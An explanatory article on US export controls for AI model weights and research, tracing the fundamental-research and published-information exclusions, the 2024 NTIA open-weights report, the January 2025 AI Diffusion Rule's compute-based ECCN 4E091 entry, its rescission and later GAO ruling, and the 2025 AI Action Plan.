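# US export controls on AI model weights and published research

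## The rules before 2025: published information, fundamental research and the NTIA report

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR parts 730 to 774, restrict the export from the United States of civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. In January 2025 BIS extended the regulations to the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The new rule required a license to export the weights of the most capable closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 and formally repealed it in 2026, after briefly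 requiring a license for two models from the American company Anthropic.

Since long before these events, the EAR has excluded public information and most basic research intended for publication. It does cover unpublished technology, and BIS can require a license for it.

### Exports, the control list and two separate questions

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States is an export, so emailing a file abroad counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts. The regulations call this a deemed export and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports* page, it also exempts US permanent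 residents and people with certain protected statuses. A Chinese engineer on a work visa at a California lab is therefore a foreign person, but a Chinese colleague with a green card is not.

BIS also keeps a control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for encryption software. The D means software, and an E would mean technology. The entry also gives the government's reasons for control, which affect how strict the control is.

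The EAR involve two separate questions that people often confuse. The first is whether an item is subject to the EAR. If it is not, the exporter has no obligations under them, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states. If it is, the second question is whether this particular export needs a license, which depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and use. Many exports need none. An item that is subject to the EAR but not specifically listed on the control list is classified as EAR99. It usually needs a license only if it is going to an embargoed country or a sanctioned party, or is meant for a forbidden use such as a weapons program.

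### Published information and fundamental research

Two sections exclude certain information from the EAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024), unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes posting it on a public website, placing it in an open library, distributing it at an open conference, or selling subscriptions to anyone who wants to buy one. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm also qualifies before it is public if its author sends it to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organizers, including foreign ones, intending it to become public if they accept it. Sending it does not become a violation if the work is later rejected.

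The fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8 covers technology or software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition does not mention universities, and research at a company can qualify. A note to the section refers to a "researcher, institution or company" deciding what to do with its results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* contrast fundamental research with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, whose results firms ordinarily hold back.

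A note to section 734.8 limits the exclusion to the results of the research. If a chip maker gives a university group unpublished design details that are subject to the EAR, the group's findings may be excluded, but the design details stay controlled, and showing them to a foreign student may require a license. Under another note, a result originally meant for publication becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to keep it proprietary.

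Researchers also lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication, though they regain it when the restrictions expire. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information, and a university may delay a paper briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. Researchers keep it, too, if they voluntarily submit work for government review before publication and then release it in line with that review. The legal status of a training technique can therefore depend on whether its inventors intend to publish it, and the same notes can become subject to the regulations or cease to be, even if their content stays the same.

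The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued on 21 September 1985. American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting research from universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson had found that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this. The directive therefore made it policy that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to use classification, and to decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant.

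University groups have read the directive broadly. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, describes it as excluding university research from export controls. But the directive covers only federally funded work, and it forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control law is itself statutory. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole soon after the directive appeared. In practice, the wording of sections 734.7 and 734.8 protects researchers, and BIS can amend it.

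### Published material that stays under control

BIS has made two exceptions to section 734.7. Paragraph (b) keeps encryption software listed under ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR even after it is published, unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets criteria set elsewhere in the regulations. Under paragraph (c), a file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays subject to the EAR even if it is posted online for anyone to download. BIS added this paragraph in January 2020. A court injunction delayed part of the change until 2021, and in April 2024 BIS widened the paragraph from one firearm entry on the control list to four, according to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*.

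The narrow gun exception covers a file that a machine can use directly to make the object, but not an article explaining how guns work. Someone who wanted to control open model weights but not papers about them could draw the same distinction.

The encryption rules were once much broader, and two academics challenged them in court under the First Amendment. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1997 she found the encryption export rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999 because the rules gave officials boundless discretion and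 applicants too few procedural safeguards.

That appellate ruling is not precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to continue, without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. According to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Patel relied on a government lawyer's assurances that the authorities would not enforce several parts of those rules against researchers.

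Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but that he would need a license for an electronic version if it contained software classified under 5D002. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security interests can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harms are real and that the regulation will reduce them. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the amended rules.

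*Junger* remains binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but the appeals court struck nothing down. Its reasoning relies on the fact that people read source code. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the case leaves open whether weights count as speech, a dispute that returned in 2026.

### One lab, five items

Suppose an American lab in 2024 wrote a paper and released some code and downloadable weights, but withheld the weights of a stronger model and the method used to train it.

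| Item | Subject to the EAR in 2024? | License needed in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, posted online or under review for publication | No | No |
| Public code | No, unless it falls under the encryption exception | No, outside that exception |
| Downloadable weights | No, if anyone may pass them on | No |
| Private weights | Yes, if the lab means to keep them private | Usually no |
| Unpublished training method | Yes, if the lab means to keep it secret | Usually no |

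The last two rows show why the two questions need separate answers. The lab's private weights and secret method were subject to the regulations, but the control list had no entry for advanced model weights as such until BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. Before then, such items would ordinarily have been EAR99, and the lab could have sent them to most of the world without a license. It would have needed a license to send them to an embargoed country or a sanctioned company, and a model or method specific to something already on the list, such as a weapon component, could have fallen under that item's entry.

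The third row is open to dispute because section 734.7 requires that the public be free to pass the material on. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) observed that some AI licenses restrict both use and redistribution. A strict reader of section 734.7 could argue that weights under such a license are not "published", however many people have downloaded them. The point hardly mattered in 2024, because no license requirement applied to unpublished weights.

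### The NTIA report on open weights

The report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, was the government's first full attempt to decide whether open weights should stay unrestricted. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023, in section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons. NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and published its findings in July.

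The analysis turns on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what the world already faces. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for these models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

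The third condition exists because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Taken alone, it could be used to justify every new release, since each one raises the baseline for the next. NTIA tried to prevent that reading by adding that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

NTIA concluded that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It expected that later models might, especially if developers trained them on sensitive biological data or improved their multi-step reasoning. It also noted that making a weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a model's advice does not supply. The evidence on hacking was equally unsettled. Attackers could fine-tune open models to write malware, but they already had free tools such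 as Metasploit, and NTIA thought the clearest near-term gain for them was in phishing.

The NTIA report's strongest argument for control was that open weights could help rival states. Many American open models were better than most closed models built elsewhere, so foreign developers could skip the cost of training their own. They could then run the weights on their own machines, where no American company could see a military use. The United States restricts chip exports to slow the training of advanced models abroad, but published weights give foreign developers a model that is already trained. However, OpenAI had told NTIA that it had caught state-affiliated hackers using ChatGPT, a closed model. Closed access had helped OpenAI stop them, but the episode also suggested that adversaries will use closed models even when open ones are available. NTIA wrote that it was unknown how much open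 weights added to foreign military research.

The benefits of open weights were easier to document. Academics without their own large models were using them for safety research, and firms could run a model on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. Open weights also let foreign developers build on American models instead of a rival country's. Restrictions might achieve little if other countries released comparable models.

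NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to restrict open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Possible actions ranged from banning the release of certain weights to measures that don't restrict the models themselves, such as controls on dangerous materials.

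NTIA set no numerical threshold in this advice, but it illustrated the method with a sample decision grid for weapons. The grid's two axes are the training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. If the person needs a doctorate and the materials are heavily regulated, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could do it even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only option the grid lists is restricting models.

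NTIA conceded that, under a policy of waiting, proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released, when restrictions no longer work. It proposed testing the leading closed models because it expected open models to match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". The plan works only if that interval is long enough and someone is monitoring the risks, and NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of them.

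The NTIA report was also vague about legal authority. It listed export controls among the possible restrictions and suggested that the Export Administration Act might authorize them, although Congress had repealed most of that act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act. Section 734.7 was a more practical obstacle. It already had exceptions for encryption software and files for making guns, but as long as freely downloadable weights counted as published, BIS could not require a license for them without first adding a third.

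## The January 2025 rule: a license for closed weights, none for open weights

Six months after the NTIA report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a license requirement for unpublished model weights but did not restrict published ones. The requirement was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerns exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, but weights have their own entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so the license requirement was never applied.

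### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covers the weights, or "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the number of operations because it considered this a reasonable proxy for capability, though it promised to consider better measures. It chose 10^26 because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities much easier. The threshold was roughly double the operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the entry covered no existing model.

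A developer had to count the initial training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not data collection. For a simple network, the entry counts two operations per parameter for each piece of data when the model produces an output and four more when training corrects the model, so the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of data. By this formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes 9×10^25 operations, which is just under the threshold, while training it on 35 trillion tokens would exceed it.

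Developers also train models on text written by other models, which could have let them avoid the count, so BIS addressed this in a technical note. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a lab used 2×10^25 operations to train a small model, a fifth of them on text from its own closed model, which had taken 9×10^25 operations to train. The small model would count as slightly more than 1.1×10^26 operations and fall under the entry.

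### Who could receive the weights

An exporter needed a license to send these weights to any country, including allies. BIS contradicted itself on how it would judge applications. In one passage of the preamble, it applied a presumption of denial to "every license application", because a single diversion could create copies that could not be recovered. A page later, it promised a presumption of approval for 18 allied destinations: twelve European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The binding text, section 742.6(b)(14), sets a presumption of denial for recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the United States and those 18 destinations, and no presumption either way for other recipients. The London office of an Indian company would therefore have faced a presumption of denial.

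Most allied companies would not have needed a license, because BIS created License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). Exporters could use it to send weights to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or a listed destination. The receiving facility could be anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. An American lab could have kept its best model in its own data center in Brazil, but it could not have used the exception to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

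To use the exception, the operator had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organization's data, vet the staff, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access over it only through a narrow interface that it had checked for resistance to extraction.

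Weights under 4E091 counted as technology, so showing them to a foreign person inside the United States would ordinarily have been a deemed export. BIS waived the license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed destination. The waiver let a Chinese engineer on a work visa at a California lab keep working with the weights, but it did not cover a visiting student.

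BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. Under a new paragraph in section 734.9, the weights of a foreign closed model of this size were subject to the EAR if its developer had trained it on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with American technology. A French lab that trained such a model in France would have needed an American license to sell the weights to a company in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

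BIS considered it a "red flag" for illegal export if a cloud provider helped train a 4E091 model for a customer whose parent company was outside the listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. Otherwise, the provider risked aiding a violation.

The rule put no new limits on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A company in India that could not receive the weights could still pay to use the model. BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from advanced models while developers kept the weights and maintained safeguards, which are easier to remove for anyone who has the weights.

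### The two notes, with numbers

Two notes to the entry made the threshold depend on the best open model. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model that matches the best open model on common benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Under Note 2, a closed model trained with fewer than N operations needed no license. Since the entry itself started at 10^26 operations, a closed model needed a license only if its training reached the higher of 10^26 and N. BIS added that N should not fall as algorithms improve, so it could only go up. Exporters could determine N from BIS guidance or from technical opinions by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify their model.

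Note 1 excluded published weights and models derived from them with limited further training. The limit was the higher of 2.5×10^25 operations and 25 percent of the Note 2 figure. The preamble gives 2×10^25, but the regulation has 2.5×10^25, which is a quarter of 10^26. If the Note 2 figure means N, the limit was always a quarter of the threshold for closed models. The wording is not entirely clear, and Perkins Coie read the 25 percent as a share of the total training operations.

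| | N = 4×10^25 | N = 2×10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models need a license from | 10^26 | 2×10^26 |
| Further training allowed on a published model | 2.5×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| Closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations | License needed | No license |

A model that exceeded the limit on further training needed a license only if its total training operations also reached the threshold. If N was 4×10^25 and a company added 4×10^25 operations to a published model trained with the same number, the total was 8×10^25 and the new model needed no license. Adding the same number to a published model trained with 9×10^25 operations would have produced a controlled model.

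As the last row of the table shows, if a lab anywhere published a model that raised N from 4×10^25 to 2×10^26, every closed model between 10^26 and 2×10^26 would no longer need an export license, without any action by BIS. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download.

But Note 2 compares training operations, not capabilities. BIS observed that closed developers had private algorithms that achieved more with the same computing power. A closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations and better private methods could outperform the best open model and still qualify for the exclusion. N also depends on the best published methods, so a lab that released a powerful model along with a method for training it with little computing power might hardly raise N.

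### Why open weights stayed free

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. Besides the safety research that NTIA had pointed to, BIS cited work on defenses against cyberattacks and leading translation applications that small companies had built on open models. Independent researchers and governments could examine the models for dangers. Following NTIA's advice, BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

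The exemption did not change the status of published weights, because section 734.7 already put them outside the EAR. Note 1 cites that section. BIS added an allowance for privately modified versions of open models, which would otherwise have been ordinary unpublished technology, and an exclusion for closed models below N. BIS also stated in its conditions for foreign data centers that those conditions did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

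Under the rule, a lab with a closed model trained with 3×10^26 operations might need a license to send the weights to one company in India, and BIS would presumptively refuse it, yet the lab needed no license to post the weights for everyone, including the Chinese military. In January 2025 this was hypothetical, since no known open model had been trained with that much compute, and a company that had spent heavily on training had little reason to give the weights away just to avoid a license application. But no part of the rule would automatically apply if a developer did publish such a model.

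The fundamental research exclusion might also have exempted some unpublished weights. A control-list entry applies only to items that are subject to the EAR, and the rule did not amend section 734.8, which contains the exclusion. Suppose a group of universities trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, accepted no restrictions on publication and planned to release the weights after a few months of testing. On an ordinary reading, the group could have shared the weights with a partner in Brazil before releasing them. A company that planned to publish a paper but keep the weights private could not have used the exclusion to share them, because it covers only what the researchers intend to publish.

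The rule would have been harder to apply to a company that planned to build products on its weights before eventually releasing them. BIS could have argued that a commercial training run is industrial development, not fundamental research. Since hardly anyone outside industry could afford 10^26 operations, most disputes would probably have been about this distinction.

### The case for controlling weights but not algorithms

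ECCN 4E091 covers the weights that training produces, but not the methods used to produce them. BIS argued that requiring a license for a model's architecture and the code around it would achieve little, because these are often already public or outsiders can work them out from the finished model. They are also useless alone, because an untrained model produces meaningless output. Training an advanced model takes vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for months. A rival who had the architecture would therefore still need either the finished weights or the chips, and BIS was restricting both. Weights were easier to steal than chips, since a thief can copy them instantly and send them anywhere.

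The argument is good for methods that are already public but weaker for secret ones, which BIS could have controlled. BIS gave private algorithms as one reason closed models were ahead of open ones. Its security conditions for foreign data centers required operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the same high level as weights, but it created no control list entry for those techniques. A lab that needed a license to send its weights to a company in India could normally have emailed that company the secret method used to train them without a license.

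The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, weeks before the rule, and published both the weights and a detailed account of how it had built them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule's formula, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that the training took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B had used 11 times as many chip-hours, according to InfoQ (2025). *LLMs4All* rates V3 as equal to leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and puts R1, another open model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, on a par with OpenAI's o1 in reasoning.

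This is stronger evidence against the threshold than against the decision to control weights rather than algorithms. DeepSeek had matched leading American models with a small fraction of 10^26 operations, so the number of operations was a poor guide to capability when developers used different methods. It had not needed a copy of American weights, so a license requirement for them would not have stopped it. But BIS had assumed that foreign suppliers would offer models of that level and had never expected to stop them. DeepSeek did need chips, and the H800s it used were a version of Nvidia's leading chip made for the Chinese market under the export limits of 2022, before BIS tightened them in 2023.

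DeepSeek's releases also illustrate the problem with N. V3 was a strong open model, but its published recipe was so efficient that matching it took only about 3×10^24 operations. An open model could therefore be as good as the best closed ones without raising the threshold above 10^26.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover. How fast this happens is disputed. Ho and colleagues estimated in an influential 2024 paper that the operations needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an improvement of about 2.83 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for about 2.1 times a year over the same period. If either rate had continued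 from January 2025, the operations needed to match a model that took 10^26 then would have fallen as follows.

| Time since January 2025 | At 2.1 times a year | At 2.83 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.3×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 3 years | 1.1×10^25 | 4.4×10^24 |

The requirement falls to a tenth after about 2.2 years at the faster rate and about 3.1 years at the slower one. Developers also train with more operations each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year among notable models, or a doubling about every six months. If the largest models started at half the threshold and grew at that pace, they would have crossed it around the middle of 2025. A fixed threshold would have caught more and more closed models while missing smaller ones with the capabilities that had worried BIS. Note 2 could raise the threshold so that it caught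 fewer closed models, but nothing in the entry could lower it to cover the smaller ones.

But these rates may not apply to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed or replaced individual techniques, and measured how much more computing the altered models needed to perform as well. Most techniques made little difference, and together they cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. The large historical gains came mainly from two changes that help more as models grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times at a weak level of performance and 29 times at a stronger one. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of several hundred times.

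That last figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers warn that small errors in the trend would change it a lot. They also measured progress against the LSTM, an old design, and rapid improvement over it doesn't guarantee any improvement over current designs. The table may therefore exaggerate how quickly the computing needed to match a 2025 model falls. On the other hand, the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cites an estimate that they brought a gain equal to that from ten times as much initial training. They also need much more computing whenever someone uses them, but ECCN 4E091 counted only the computing used in training.

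If the biggest gains depend on scale, the finding supports BIS, because a published method is then most useful to those who already have many chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that, in small-scale tests, techniques that depend on large amounts of computing did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while others helped at every size tested. Chips may limit the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that some innovations take a great many operations to develop, while others take few but need a lot of hardware for testing.

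So BIS could reasonably reply that chip controls limit what a rival can do with published research. This argument is strongest for a country or group with almost no advanced chips. A company like DeepSeek already had thousands, and a method that halves the operations needed for training helps it as much as doubling its number of chips. Export rules can do little about such a method once it is public, but the same reasoning suggests that BIS had as much cause to control a secret method as to control the chips.

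## May 2025 to early 2026: the rule abandoned and open models encouraged

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The decision to rescind included the license requirement for closed weights under ECCN 4E091, although the department's stated objections to the rule had little to do with weights.

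### Why Commerce dropped the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons for the rescission. The rule would have stifled innovation by burdening American companies with new requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement does not mention model weights or dispute BIS's earlier argument that nobody can recover them once a copy gets out.

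Industry had objected mostly to the limits on chips. Nvidia, which sells most of them, was the best-known opponent, according to the research firm Kharon. Critics thought the restrictions were too broad and expected foreign competitors to take the sales that American companies lost, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* adds that companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India lobbied against the rule, and that friendly countries such as Israel and Iceland were outside the top tier and had no clear way to join it.

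Most of these arguments are weak when applied to 4E091. The entry covered no existing model when BIS wrote it, allied companies could have received weights under a license exception, and customers elsewhere could still have paid to use a model over the internet. The point about foreign competitors applies better, since an Indian company that could not get an American lab's weights could download DeepSeek's, but BIS did not make that argument.

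The Biden administration had called the rule necessary for national security, and the law firm Steptoe notes that some AI companies publicly backed it. One of them, Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that the United States should protect its lead in computing power, and it wanted some of the chip limits to be tighter.

Another argument for the rule, made in *Throwing Away the Toaster*, was that rescinding it would reopen a gap in the chip controls. BIS's 2022 rules did not cover renting computing power from cloud providers, and BIS acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese developers might use such rentals to get around the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule partly closed this gap by treating some training done for foreign customers as a likely illegal export of 4E091 weights.

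The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to cover some of it with guidance issued on the same day. Under its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a company may need a license to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. In two other documents, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips.

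The policy statement applies based on what a model is for, whereas 4E091 applied based on how many operations were used to train it. The statement therefore covers small models as well as large ones, but a cloud provider that trains an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese company does not need a license on this ground. It also covers services by Americans, so an American engineer who helped a Chinese intelligence agency retrain an open-weight model could need a license, even though the agency could download the original weights freely.

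### A rule still in force but not enforced

BIS promised to publish a formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and later a replacement. Its press release could not itself repeal the regulation, and the rule's text, including 4E091, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had not separately addressed the controls on weights, so it was unclear whether BIS would abandon them or bring them back in another form.

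In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress vote to cancel them. In its decision of 12 May 2026, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO considered the planned repeal separately from the order not to enforce.

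Commerce had published two versions of its press release. In one it said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this and found no final repeal for Congress to review. But GAO also found that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", and treated the order not to enforce the rule as a final decision.

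Commerce replied that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, as every agency does. GAO distinguished between setting enforcement priorities and suspending a rule for everyone. It had earlier decided that a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings was not a reviewable rule, because it did not change people's duties under immigration law. But Commerce had in practice released every exporter from the licensing requirements, so GAO concluded that it should have submitted the policy to Congress.

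The decision mainly made companies less certain of their position. It did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule, and Congress could have cancelled the policy only with the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue an export that Commerce had ignored in 2025. The exporter could answer that it had relied on the department's public promise.

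None of this affected open weights, which stayed outside the EAR throughout.

### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's administration set out its own policy on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. The plan encourages open-source and open-weight models (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policies). Some of its reasons, such as academic research and work with confidential data, also appear in the 2024 NTIA report. The plan adds that startups can build on open models without depending on one supplier.

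The White House put more weight than NTIA had on competition between countries. It said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become worldwide standards in business and research, and it wanted those standards to rest on American models. NTIA had also mentioned this benefit, but had weighed it against the risk that open weights might help foreign militaries. The plan's section on open models does not discuss that risk.

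It leaves the choice to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's role is to create a supportive environment, and the recommended measures are modest:

- Help startups and academics buy large amounts of computing power without long contracts, by developing markets like those for commodities.
- Give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a government pilot program.
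- Publish a new national plan for AI research.
- Have NTIA bring companies together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

These measures make it easier to build and use open models, but they neither require a developer to release one nor change the export rules.

The White House wanted to sell more to friendly countries and less to rivals. The plan proposes exporting packages of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. Under 4E091, by contrast, an application to send advanced closed weights to a Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial. For rivals, the plan proposes checking the location of advanced chips, watching more closely for smuggling, and restricting more of the parts that go into chip-making machines, but it does not propose a license for weights.

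Closed models come up in a short passage on theft. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials were to work with leading developers to protect AI innovations from hackers and disloyal employees. This is consistent with support for open models as long as developers decide what to keep secret, because the government can help a lab publish one model and protect another.

The conflict arises when a developer wants to publish a model that security officials would prefer to keep from China. The plan aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but anyone who downloads open weights gets the result of that investment for free. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

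The White House could reasonably answer that China already had strong open models, so withholding American ones would deny Chinese developers little and lead developers in other countries to build on Chinese models. That holds only if American models are no more dangerous than those already available. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, is to test whether leading models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, because American models are likely to show what adversaries will soon have. This resembles NTIA's proposal to use closed models as an early warning, but NTIA also wanted thresholds that would lead to action, and the plan has none for open weights.

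### Open releases after the plan

On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their license lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, which avoids the question of whether weights under a restrictive license count as "published". The plan probably did not cause the release, since *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) had already noted in February that OpenAI was considering a more open strategy.

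OpenAI would probably not have needed a license for these weights under the AI Diffusion Rule even if it had kept them private. The larger model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token. By the rule's basic formula, it would have reached 10^26 operations only after training on more than 3,000 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The rule might have counted more operations if OpenAI had relied heavily on text generated by one of its closed models.

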